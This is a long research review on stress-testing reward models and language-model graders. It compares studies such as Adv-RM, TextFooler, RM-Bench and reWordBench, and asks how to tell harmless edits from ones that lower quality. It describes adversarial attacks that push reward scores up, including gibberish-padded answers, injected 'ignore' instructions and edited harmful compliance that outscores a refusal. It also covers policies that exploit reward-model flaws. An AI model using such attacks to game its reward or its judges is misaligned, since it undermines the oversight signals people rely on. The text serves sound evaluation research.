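Training on paraphrases slowed most of the attacks, but stronger training did not slow them further. The rank correlation between training strength and the number of steps needed for string-level attacks was 0.14, compared with 0.92 for training on string-level edits. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrases out of their combined defence.

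Search effort probably explains much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues tested one version of each altered example, while Tamber and colleagues tried up to 131,072 candidates for each response. Suppose training halves the chance that one altered text flips a ranking, from 10% to 5%. A test with a single try shows the whole improvement. If an attack makes n independent tries, its chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each try. With 100 tries, that chance is over 99% with or without the training, so the improvement almost disappears. Real searches build on their best results instead of making independent tries, which should make them even more effective. Wu and colleagues expected attacks aimed at a particular model to do more damage than their fixed transformations.

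Search may not fully explain why paraphrase training helped little, because Tamber and colleagues found that it also generally helped little in a test with a single edit. But that test counted any increase in score as a failure, however small. Paraphrase training penalises the size of a score change in either direction, so it could reduce an unjustified increase from 0.5 to 0.05 points and the result would still count as a failure. The training on string-level edits penalised only increases, which matches the test much more closely.

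The two studies also differ in which responses they edit. Most of Wu and colleagues' transformations change both responses in the same way, so equal shifts in score cancel out. Tamber and colleagues' searches edit only the rejected response, so its shift in score can't be cancelled this way.

The strength of the training may also matter. Tamber and colleagues considered only strengths that improved the model's loss on unaltered held-out data. Wu and colleagues accepted a loss of 1.7 to 5.7 points in original accuracy, and found that larger values of α gave more protection when the prompt contained a copy of the chosen response and an instruction to ignore it. Wu and colleagues' model may therefore have received much heavier paraphrase training. Comparing the weights can't confirm this, because the two studies used different training objectives and score scales.

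Both results can be true if paraphrase training makes a typical rewording less likely to change a preference but leaves enough weaknesses for a long search to find one. Running both tests on the same models, with 1, 10, 100 and more candidates per response, would show at how many candidates the benefit disappears.

The benefit of paraphrase training appears to hold under at least a modest amount of selection. Wu and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and used each reward model to pick the best. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, as judge, preferred the paraphrase-trained model's picks to the standard model's more often than the reverse. When the two picks were nearly equal in length, the paraphrase-trained model's pick won 58% of comparisons on RewardBench prompts and 57% on prompts from UltraFeedback, another dataset. All the candidates were ordinary chatbot responses, whereas long string-level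 searches produce mostly nonsense. Paraphrase training therefore seems useful for a reward model that will choose among fluent answers, but it should not count as evidence that the model resists edits found by search.

### Meaning checks in studies of language-model graders

Two 2026 studies attacked language models that grade text by giving them rewritten versions, and checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The same checks would suit reward-model tests, provided they also detect changes in quality.

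*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) rewrote the abstracts of scientific papers. The attack produced eight rewrites in each of 32 search rounds and discarded any whose BERTScore against the original was below 0.85. To check fluency, it also discarded rewrites that were much less predictable to a language model than the original. Kaneko chose the BERTScore threshold from three candidate values on a separate set of papers. He acknowledges that BERTScore may not fully capture whether two abstracts make the same claims.

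Three doctoral students then rated 64 of the abstracts for sameness of meaning, giving each a 0 (completely different), 1 or 2 (perfectly the same). Their average ratings were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, compared with 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5 for ordinary paraphrases. An average of 1.7 still allows for some changes in meaning, since it implies that between 15% and 30% of the abstracts scored below 2.

The students also rated how natural the writing was, but not whether the new abstract was better. This is a serious gap because the search prompt asked for paraphrases likely to receive a higher score, and a paraphraser could comply by explaining the same findings more clearly. Such an abstract would pass both checks and might deserve a higher score, so the increase would not show that the grader had made a mistake.

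In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) studied style changes in chatbot answers. They used a sentence encoder to compare each original answer with its final version and found average cosine similarities of 0.916 and 0.906 on two benchmarks. These averages were not thresholds that every answer had to meet. The standard deviations were 0.119 and 0.132, larger than the distance from each average to the maximum of 1, so some answers must have fallen well below 0.9.

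GPT-5 also rated how well each type of edit preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column gives the likely effect on a reader who asked an ordinary question.

| Edit | GPT-5's rating | Likely effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the answer into a bulleted list | 1.000 | Better or worse, depending on the content |
| Converting the answer to JSON, a data format | 1.000 | Usually much worse |
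| Adding redundant sentences | 1.000 | Usually worse |
| Adding Markdown formatting | 0.991 | Often better |
| Weaving in an irrelevant detail | 0.950 | Worse |
| Making the tone cheerful | 0.887 | Depends on the question |
| Adding an invented book citation | 0.717 | Worse, because the source doesn't exist |

Three edits received perfect ratings, although two of them would usually make an answer worse and the third could change its quality in either direction. The invented citation had the lowest rating, 0.717, which is still well towards the "same meaning" end of the scale. A length band would catch much of the padding, and a ban on new factual claims would exclude the citation. GPT-5 rated each type of edit separately, but an attack could apply several in succession over 25 rounds, so the ratings don't measure the combined change.

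In an attack that raises the score of a rejected response, padding and invented citations do not weaken the finding. Formatting that makes the answer easier to read is more of a problem, because the higher score may be at least partly deserved. GPT-5 rated added formatting 0.991 and irrelevant details 0.950, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have accepted both. To tell the two apart, raters would have to judge which version answers the prompt better.

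## Whether a small edit leaves response quality unchanged

The mismatch between the size of an edit and its effect on quality also occurs outside dosing instructions. The table shows small and large edits to four short answers: a multiplication, a line of Python that adds tax to a price, advice on taking a slow-release tablet, and a thank-you message for a neighbour.

| | Arithmetic | Code | Medical advice | Chat |
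|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 × 15 = 180 | `return price + tax` | Do not crush the tablet. | Thanks so much for watering my plants! |
| Small edit, quality kept | 12 x 15 = 180 | `return (price + tax)` | Don't crush the tablet. | Thanks so much for watering my plants. |
| Small edit, quality changed | 12 × 15 = 130 | `return price - tax` | Do crush the tablet. | Thanks so much for watering my pants! |
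| Large edit, quality kept | Ten fifteens are 150, and two more make 180. | `return sum([price, tax])` | Swallow it whole. | You kept my plants alive, and I'm so grateful! |
| Large edit, quality changed | Ten fifteens are 150, and two more make 170. | `return max([price, tax])` | Grind it to a powder first. | This message confirms receipt of plant-watering services. |

Each small edit in the table changes at most four characters. In the arithmetic, code and chat columns, the harmful small edit is no larger than the harmless one, so a character limit can't separate them. Quality also depends on more than meaning. The last thank-you message still acknowledges that the neighbour watered the plants, but few people would want to send it.

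### Checking that the score falls when it should

A reward model that gave every response a score of 3 would never change its score under attack, but it would be useless. Testers therefore also need edits that lower quality, to check that the score falls.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, developed a test of this kind for other language tasks. They ask the people who build a dataset to make small edits to its test examples, usually ones that change the correct answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for example, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. Formally, a contrast set around an input x is a sample from

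{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct output for x′. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every member right, which is a demanding standard. If a model gets each of four examples right 90% of the time, independently, it will be consistent on only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of such sets.

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. Adversarial edits are meant to change the model's output but not the correct one, while the edits in a contrast set change the correct output. Experts, rather than a numerical distance, determine which edits are small but meaningful. No model is used to choose the edits, because edits chosen to fool one model would reflect that model's quirks. Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets for ten datasets than on the original tests. About a person-week of work can produce around 1,000 examples.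 Doing well on a contrast set is still weak evidence that a model handles small edits correctly, since nobody can label every text near the original.

A tester can evaluate a reward model with a ranking instead of a label. The original response must outscore every damaged version, so the tester doesn't need to decide how far the score should fall. Some damaging edits are easy to automate, such as changing the final figure in a correct calculation.

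Rephrasing barely changed the scores of the two process reward models in *Reward Under Attack*. When GPT-4o inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model's score fell by a full point for some solutions but stayed almost unchanged for many others. The Skywork model's penalties were weaker overall. It helps to run both kinds of test, because rephrasing alone would have made both models appear robust.

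### Subtle errors and small edits

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on responses with subtle errors. Its opening example is a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, which URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the explanation wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.01 gap gives the correct version a 50.25% chance of being preferred. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above the correct version's.

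Most of RM-Bench doesn't consist of small edits. For open-ended chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o introduce factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked that each original was correct and each altered version was wrong. For maths and code, they sampled several solutions from GPT-4o and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so the two may differ throughout. Even in chat, the wrong answers in the most detailed format average 489 tokens, compared with 423 for the correct ones. RM-Bench therefore measures sensitivity to subtle errors, but its results can't show how a reward model responds to a given number of edits.

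Each answer also comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Liu and colleagues compare every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, a leading Skywork reward model chose the correct answer only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It averaged 70.1% across all comparisons.

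Reward models have since improved greatly on RM-Bench, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 results show. Researchers still use it, including for *RightDiff* (2026), a method for training reward models that write out their judgements.

Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. For its factuality questions, *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared wrong answers that a model produced on its own with ones it produced when told to include subtle errors. Reward models did worst on sets whose wrong answers were all natural. A contrast set of planted errors could therefore overstate a reward model's sensitivity to a policy's own mistakes.

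### When the prompt changes instead

A small edit to a prompt can change the quality of a response even when the response stays the same. "Random Access Memory" is the right answer to "What does RAM stand for in computing?" but the wrong one if "RAM" is changed to "ROM". In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. They tested whether a reward model scored the right answer to each prompt above the other prompt's answer, and whether it scored each answer higher with its own prompt than with the other one.

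Reward models built on LLaMA-7B were right 53.6% of the time when choosing an answer and 49.4% when choosing a prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Majority votes of three members of the research team were right 82.8% and 81.7% of the time. The models were small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's reward models.

Shen and colleagues kept prompt pairs whose sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, which they considered similar but not equivalent. A meaning filter that used the same encoder with a threshold of 0.7 would accept all of these pairs, so any test that edits prompts should check that the original response still answers the edited prompt.

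### Why a constant score is the wrong goal

If a small edit can change quality, a reward model whose score stays constant under all small edits must be wrong about some of them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made this argument for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They distinguish two kinds of failure within a distance ε of an input: sensitivity failures, where the model's output changes although the true label doesn't, and invariance failures, where the true label changes but the model's output doesn't.

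The smallest change that alters the true label of x has size ε*(x). If a model is right about x and its output stays constant for all changes up to some size ε larger than ε*(x), it must be wrong about the input whose label changed. A smaller ε avoids this error, but the model may still fail on harmless changes larger than ε. When some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones, as in the table of short answers, no value of ε rules out both failures.

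Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They examined a classifier that came with a proof: for 87% of test images, it would keep giving the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered 100 digits within that limit, trying to turn them into other digits. People saw a different digit in 37% of the altered images. The classifier still gave the original label for 96% of them, and agreed with people on only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.)

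One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. People saw a new digit in 88% of them, and the classifier agreed with people on 12%. The proof was mathematically correct, but it falsely assumed that changing each pixel by up to 0.4 leaves the digit the same. Training against larger changes also made models agree with people less often on the altered digits.

A better distance measure would solve the problem if it always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the original task. With such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough to label every new input correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. A perfect distance measure for responses would likewise be a perfect judge of quality. The proof doesn't rule out an imperfect measure that works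 well enough for a narrow set of edits, such as misspellings.

### Guarantees stated in edit distance

The same argument applies to a reward model with a guaranteed limit on how much its score can change. If editing one character of any text moves the score by at most δ, then two texts that are n edits apart differ in score by at most nδ. "Do not crush the tablet" and "Do crush the tablet" are four edits apart, so their scores differ by at most 4δ.

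A value of δ = 0.05 limits the score difference between the two tablet instructions to 0.2 points, which gives the safe one at most a 55% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. For "12 × 15 = 180" against "12 × 15 = 130", the limit is 51.2%. A reward model with this guarantee can't strongly favor the correct answer in either pair, even though δ = 0.05 sounds like excellent robustness.

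Existing guarantees for news-topic classifiers cover edits to one or two characters, which rarely change an article's topic. Response quality can depend on a single digit, so ε*(x) is one character for many responses. It makes more sense to guarantee stability under a list of permitted edits. The list should exclude changes to numbers, units and negations, as it should for an attack. It should also exclude typos that produce another real word, such as "pants" for "plants", and changes to operators.

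Training for robustness doesn't have to make a model insensitive to errors. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates this with a linear classifier, which multiplies its input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value limits how much the output can change in response to an input change of a given size. Its smallest singular value and its null space (the changes that don't affect the output) describe what the classifier misses. These properties can vary separately, so a model can be stable and still respond to the changes that matter.

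Training seems to work better when it targets harmless edits instead of all edits below a certain size. Shen and colleagues replaced words in training responses with synonyms as part of a method for making reward models more consistent. The full method raised accuracy to 57.3% for choosing answers and 54.1% for choosing prompts, compared with 55.6% and 53.2% without the synonym step. Learning from synonyms therefore seems to have made the models slightly better at telling similar prompts apart. In the MNIST experiments, training on slightly rotated and shifted digits also brought robust models closer to human judgements, though they still did worse than a model with no robustness training.

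The form of the penalty matters too. Tamber and colleagues penalise only increases in score, so the score can still fall when an edit introduces an error. Their penalty is wrong only when an edit improves the response, such as by changing 130 back to 180, and random edits rarely do that. Their defended model averaged 62.9% accuracy on two preference benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for the undefended model. The loss is small, but neither benchmark isolates small, damaging edits. Running a contrast set before and after training would be a more direct test.

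By contrast, Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty discourages changes in both directions, and their model lost accuracy on unaltered responses. Excessive invariance could explain this, but they didn't test that explanation.

### Edits that keep the meaning but lower quality

Some edits make a response worse without changing its meaning. Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks on each side of a response, introduce typos, and minify Python code by shortening variable names and removing unnecessary spaces. A minified function returns the same results as the original and would pass the same unit tests, which are about as precise a check on meaning as is available. But a programmer who had to maintain the code would reasonably prefer the original, so a lower score for the minified version isn't an error.

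This is why reWordBench applies the same kind of edit to both responses and checks only their ranking. A little algebra shows when that works. Let g be the amount by which the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Let h_c and h_r be the loss of quality that the edits cause in the chosen and rejected responses. After the edits, the chosen response's lead is g − h_c + h_r, so the ranking should stay the same as long as

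g > h_c − h_r

If both edits do equal harm, the right-hand side is zero and any flip is an error. A flip is also an error if the harm differs somewhat but the initial lead is large enough. For example, one of the code tests adds the comment "bad" after each line of the correct function and "good" after each line of the wrong one. The working function should still score higher than the broken one despite the misleading comments.

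The remedy fails when the edit harms the chosen response much more than the rejected one. One reWordBench example asks for two ocean animals. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", presumably rejected because it names three. One of the benchmark's transformations deletes a random word from each response. This removes an animal from the three-word chosen response with probability 2/3. It removes an animal from the eight-word rejected response with probability 3/8, and that response then names two, as the user asked.

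Both things happen in 2/3 × 3/8 = 1/4 of cases. The reward model might then compare "Dolphin and." with "Common ocean animals include whales, and dolphins." It should prefer the second, which was originally the rejected response, but the benchmark would count this as an error unless its similarity threshold had excluded the shortened answer. Such cases are most likely when one response is very short. Reporting flips separately for pairs of similar and different lengths would show how much these cases affect the result.

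Paired edits can also hide a flaw. Suppose adding quotation marks raises every score by two points. The ranking stays the same when both responses are edited, so the paired test misses the flaw, but a policy trained on these scores could gain two points by adding quotation marks to every response.

A tester can catch this by editing only the rejected response and comparing it with the original chosen one. Then h_c = 0, so the condition holds as long as the edit doesn't improve the rejected response. The tester doesn't need to assume that two edits did equal harm.

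### Edits that improve the response

Editing only the rejected response gives misleading results if the edits improve it. This may have partly happened in one example published by Tamber and colleagues. The prompt asks for help producing abusive content. The chosen response refuses, while the rejected one complies by giving a series of steps. Their attack made 195 word swaps in the later steps, using replacements proposed by a masked language model, and the edited response outscored the refusal.

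The new text is more explicit that the guide is only for discussion and that producing such content is illegal. Human judges might well consider these cautions a slight improvement, so the reward model's somewhat higher score may be justified. This interpretation is not a finding of the paper.

Even on this reading, the flip looks like an error. The attack left the earlier steps unchanged, so the response still gives much of the help it should have refused. The swaps also made parts of the text less coherent, which lowers its quality. In the inequality, h_r may be slightly negative, but the refusal's lead is probably much larger. The size of the score increase is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw than the flip.

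Tamber and colleagues raise a similar concern about their single-edit test, which counts any increase in score as a failure. They suggest that many failures from masked-language-model swaps could involve valid replacements, and that small increases from these may not matter. To separate deserved increases from errors, someone has to compare the edited response with its original, to see whether it improved, and with the chosen response, to see whether the flip was wrong.

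### Subtracting the change in quality

If a tester can measure quality before and after an attack, it is possible to subtract the deserved part of a score change. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, do this for language models that grade responses. For N attacked responses, they calculate

iSDR = (1/N) Σ [ζ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ) − (qᵢ − q̂ᵢ)]

Here s is the judge's score, q is a separate measure of content quality (written s_e in the paper), and ζ is a scaling factor for the judge's score. The hats mark values from before the attack, so a positive result means the score rose by more than the measured quality did. Reading the hats as "after" would reverse the sign.

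Suppose a judge gives scores out of 10, quality runs from 0 to 1, and ζ = 0.1 converts scores to the quality scale. If an attack raises the score from 4 to 7 and measured quality from 0.40 to 0.50, the corrected difference is 0.1 × 3 − 0.10 = 0.20. The improvement in quality justifies a third of the score increase. The table compares this with other outcomes.

| What happened | Judge's score | Measured quality | Corrected difference |
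|---|---|---|---|
| Score rose, quality stayed the same | 4 → 7 | 0.40 → 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Score rose more than quality | 4 → 7 | 0.40 → 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Score and quality rose equally | 4 → 7 | 0.40 → 0.70 | 0 |
| Score stayed the same, quality fell | 4 → 4 | 0.40 → 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Score fell less than quality | 4 → 3 | 0.40 → 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Score fell, quality stayed the same | 4 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.40 | −0.30 |

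The corrected difference also detects excessive invariance, since it is positive when quality falls and the score doesn't fall with it. But an average can hide errors. If half the responses had a corrected difference of +0.30 and the other half −0.30, the average would be zero although every score was wrong. Publishing the full distribution avoids this.

For judges that score one response at a time, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the corrected difference is above zero. An attack can therefore succeed while lowering the score, as in the table's fifth row. About half the attempts would also count as successes if an edit had no real effect and the measurement errors were equally likely to be positive or negative. Running harmless edits through the same procedure would show what success rate to expect from noise alone.

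A high success rate under this rule also doesn't mean the judge would choose the wrong response. The strongest attack in the study, which inserts fixed text templates, succeeded 94.55% of the time by the corrected difference. But when the judge compared the attacked response directly with a better reference answer, it failed to choose the reference 51.06% of the time.

To use the correction on a reward model, a tester has to estimate ζ, because reward scores have no fixed scale. The estimate can change the sign of the result. Suppose an edit raises the reward by 1.5 points and measured quality by 0.20. With ζ = 0.1, the corrected difference is −0.05, which suggests the reward rose too little. With ζ = 0.2, it is +0.10, which suggests the reward rose too much. A tester can estimate ζ by collecting quality ratings for unedited responses to the same prompts and measuring how much quality typically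 rises with each extra point of reward.

The quality measure must also be sensitive to the edits being tested. If it mainly compares wording with a reference answer, changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" may hardly affect its score. A reward model that missed the change would then get a corrected difference near zero, and the results would not show the error.

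## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Most tests report an attack success rate instead of a quality-corrected score difference, so they need a rule for classifying each attack as a success or failure. Researchers use two rules that look similar but can classify the same edit differently.

### Two criteria that conflict

The equal-quality criterion counts a success when the reward model's score moves while response quality stays the same. Edit limits and meaning filters serve this criterion. The quality-drop criterion counts a success when the score rises and a reference judge finds that quality fell. With y for the original response, y′ for the edited one and G for the judge's rating, the two conditions are:

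Equal quality: R(x, y′) ≠ R(x, y) and Q(x, y′) = Q(x, y)

Quality drop: R(x, y′) > R(x, y) and G(x, y′) < G(x, y)

Suppose a user asks when the library closes, and the chatbot correctly answers, "The library closes at six." Each edit below raises the reward score by two points.

| Edited answer | Quality | Equal-quality criterion | Quality-drop criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library shuts at six." | Same | Success | Failure |
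| "The library closes at nine." | Lower | Failure | Success |
| "The library closes at six, or at four on Sundays." (also true) | Higher | Failure | Failure |

A reward model that gives two extra points for the word "shuts" is flawed, but the quality-drop criterion can't detect the flaw if the edit preserves quality. A perfect judge would never report a drop for such edits, so the success rate would be zero however brittle the reward model is.

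A real judge's random errors can still produce successes, as they can with the corrected difference. Suppose an attack raises the score in 80% of cases without making any response worse. If the judge has to name the worse text and guesses, the attack has a success rate of 40%. Now suppose the judge declares a tie unless its ratings differ by more than 1 point. If the errors in those ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the judge calls the edited text worse about 8% of the time, and the success rate for the same edits falls to about 6%. If the tester counted ties as successes, the rate would be above 70%.

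The conflict arises because the tester compares the edited response with the original. It disappears when the tester compares an edited rejected response with the chosen one, as Tamber and colleagues did. A good judge can then confirm that a ranking flip is an error even if the edit preserved quality. A tester with only one response per prompt can instead count valid successes, where the score rises and quality stays the same or falls. That rule accepts both the "shuts" edit and the "nine" edit.

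### How Adv-RM defines success

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to attack reward models. The attacker writes whole responses from scratch, with no edit limit. Its training reward is higher when a response gets a high score from the target reward model and a low score from a second reward model, provided the target's score stays above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt.

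Their first experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and 8-billion-parameter target models trained on its labels. Under their standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces a pair of responses that the target and gold models rank in opposite orders.

Bukharin and colleagues found that similar responses can meet this criterion by chance, so they added a strict one. It requires the target's score to be above average for ordinary chatbot responses and the gold score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. (They describe this as the bottom 5% of ordinary responses, but in a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.)

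The table gives success rates on 128 test prompts. For TextFooler, the synonym-substitution attack, they paired each edited response with its original.

| Attack | What it may write | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | The original with synonyms substituted | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv | The original rewritten in one of five styles, such as biblical prose | 0% | 0% |
| Policy trained for too long on the target's score | Anything | 7.59% | 1.34% |
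| Adv-RM | Anything | 100% | 100% |

### What the low figures for synonym substitution mean

A harmless edit would almost never meet the strict criterion, so the 0% doesn't show that the target resists synonym substitution. Starting from an average response, the edit would have to lower the gold score by about two standard deviations. An attack that preserves quality can't do that, whatever it does to the target's score. If replacing a few words raised the target's score from average to two standard deviations above average and left the gold score unchanged, the target would have a serious flaw, but the attack would count as a failure under both criteria.

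The 18.8% rate (24 of the 128 prompts) is harder to interpret. Some substitutions probably made the response worse, and others may have lowered the gold score slightly by chance. If the target's score had risen on every prompt and the gold score had moved at random, the rate would have been about 50%. It may be lower partly because the target was trained on the gold model's labels, so edits chosen to raise the target's score tend to raise the gold score too.

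The low rates do show that this synonym search rarely finds clearly bad responses with high scores. This matters to Bukharin and colleagues because they add successful attacks to the reward model's training data as rejected responses, and a harmless rewording would be no use as one.

The gap between TextFooler and Adv-RM reflects their different search objectives as well as the edit limit. TextFooler searched only for a higher score from the target, while Adv-RM also searched for a low score from a second reward model, so its objective was much closer to the success criteria. The over-trained policy had no edit limit, yet it did worse than TextFooler under the standard criterion. Bukharin and colleagues report that the policy's responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

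One of their own variations also shows how much the attacker's objective matters. Adv-RM normally gives the second reward model's score 8 to 12 times the weight of the target's. With equal weights, its success rate fell from 92.91% to 16.41%, although it still had no edit limit. (The 92.91% matches its strict success rate on training prompts.)

The attacks also differed in how they selected attempts. Adv-RM generated four responses per prompt and kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. For TextFooler, Bukharin and colleagues kept the edit that raised the target's score most, out of 50 attempts per prompt according to the main text or 100 according to the appendix. This difference probably matters little, since the highest of 50 normally distributed scores averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. But the comparison would have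 been fairer if TextFooler's edits had been selected by disagreement too.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons or low-validity measurements". Their main example is attacks on chatbots' safety training, but a comparison of TextFooler with Adv-RM has the same weakness if a reader takes it as a measure of robustness to small edits.

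### The same attack under three reference judges

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three publicly known reward models and used people, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B as reference judges in place of the gold model. The table gives success rates, under the standard criterion, for attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

| Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
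|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 19.61% | 56% | 2% |
| Policy trained for too long | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The choice of judge changes which of the two weaker attacks looks stronger. TextFooler and the over-trained policy do equally well when people judge them, but TextFooler does much better than the policy when DeepSeek-R1 is the judge and much worse when Llama 405B is. Sampling error is too small to explain how much TextFooler's results vary between judges, since the standard errors are 5.6, 4.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

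Ties could explain much of it. The four human annotators could rate two responses as similar in quality. Each language model saw every pair in both orders, and Bukharin and colleagues recorded a preference only if the model chose the same response both times. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that always chose the first response would otherwise appear to be judging quality. But it turns every inconsistent pair into a tie, and a tie counts as a failed attack.

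The next table uses hypothetical tie rates to show how much ties alone could change an attack's measured success rate. It assumes that the reward score rose in every pair and that all three judges preferred the original in 70% of the pairs they didn't tie.

| Judge | Ties | Original preferred, among the rest | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 70% | 56% |
| People | 72% | 70% | 19.6% |
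| Llama 405B | 97% | 70% | 2.1% |

These judges agree about which text is usually better and differ only in how readily they express a preference. Publishing the tie rates would show whether this happened.

Small edits make ties more likely. When two long answers differ by a few words, the order in which a judge reads them can easily matter more than the edit. A judge that notices the changes may reasonably rate the edited version lower, because many TextFooler substitutions are clumsy. DeepSeek-R1's 56% could therefore come from detecting these flaws, and the human figure could be too low. Having people compare the pairs again with the changes highlighted would help settle this.

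Edit size can't be the whole explanation, however. People judged 83.01% of Adv-RM's attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward successful, but Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues found that this reward model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and they warn that such attacks may fool language-model judges too.

A stricter test can reduce the number of near-ties that count as successes. *RubricArmor* (2026), which attacks grading rubrics, counts an attack as successful only if the response earns full marks under the rubric and an independent judge then confirms that it contains a specific defect that substantially lowers its quality. This test should exclude a response whose only flaw is a slightly awkward synonym, while still counting one that gives the wrong closing time.

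### Using one reward model to check another

Human judgments are expensive, so a tester may use a second reward model to assess whether quality fell. The test then measures disagreement between the two models, which can differ from error in the one being tested.

| Effect of the edit on quality | Tested model's score | Checking model's score | Result under the quality-drop criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
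| Lower | Rises | Falls | Success, correctly recorded |
| Lower | Rises | Rises | Failure, so the test misses a real flaw |
| Higher | Rises | Falls | Success, although the tested model was right |

Shared errors are a particular concern because reward models often have similar training data or start from the same language model. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if all its reward models overrate it. Their gold model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, also has known errors, as it is the model that rewarded gibberish. It is a legitimate gold standard in the first experiment, where the targets learned from its labels and quality is defined by its scores, but the results may not apply to quality as people see it.

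Watermarking research has tested reward models as quality checks more directly. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text, and an attacker tries to remove it without making the text worse. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks and kept only edits that passed a check by a 20-billion-parameter InternLM reward model. They had chosen this model after comparing automatic checks with human judgments. When it classified an edited text as no worse than the original, people agreed 65.69% of the time. Reward models that scored above 94 on RewardBench often did worse than simpler checks, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a reward model can check edits reliably.

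The attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. After people compared up to 20 successful texts from each combination of attack and watermark with their originals, the estimated success rate fell to 10.5%. In one combination, an attack that replaced individual words removed the watermark from 57.89% of texts. Every edit it kept had passed the reward model's check, but people judged 19 of the 20 texts they reviewed to be worse than the originals.

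*SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026), a later watermarking study, used a tighter rule. In one attack it tested, a language model replaced a six-word span of the text 50 times. The attack kept a replacement only if the text's Skywork-Reward-V2 score stayed within 0.5 points of the original's. Comparing with the original instead of the previous version prevents the gradual drift that affected TextFooler's meaning filter.

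However, Harel-Canada and Sahai also used Skywork-Reward-V2 to measure how much each attack reduced quality. The span attack raised the average score by 1.1 points for texts from one model and 0.7 for texts from another, while randomly deleting words lowered it by 3.3 and 4.3. The span attack was bound to look harmless on this measure because it had discarded the edits that the same model scored poorly. The average increases exceed 0.5, which suggests that the rule limited only decreases in the score. Harel-Canada and Sahai recognise that reward models have blind spots and also report grammar errors, repetition and other measures, but they didn't ask people to compare the texts.

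Copying the 0.5-point rule into a reward-model test could make the result meaningless. If the tested model is also used to check the edits, and the rule limits changes in both directions, no attack can move its score by more than 0.5 points, so the model would look stable however brittle it was. Using a different model to check the edits allows larger changes, but the successes still depend on that model's errors. An average can also hide large drops in individual scores. In the same study, shuffling the sentences changed the average score little for texts from the smaller model, but 28% of the shuffled texts lost at least 3 points.

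Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, replaces equal quality with a looser condition. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, requires each variant to belong clearly to a known class, preferred or non-preferred. The attack succeeds if the reward model contradicts that class, for example by scoring a variant of the preferred response below the original non-preferred response. Like a ranking flip, this test avoids the conflict between the two criteria.

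The difficulty is establishing the variant's class. REFORM creates a low-scoring preferred response by taking the most probable next words from a policy trained to give preferred answers and choosing those that the reward model scores lowest. The variant is classed as preferred because it comes from that policy. But words that are each plausible can still form a poor answer, so Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini, a separate language model, check whether the variants still fitted their class.

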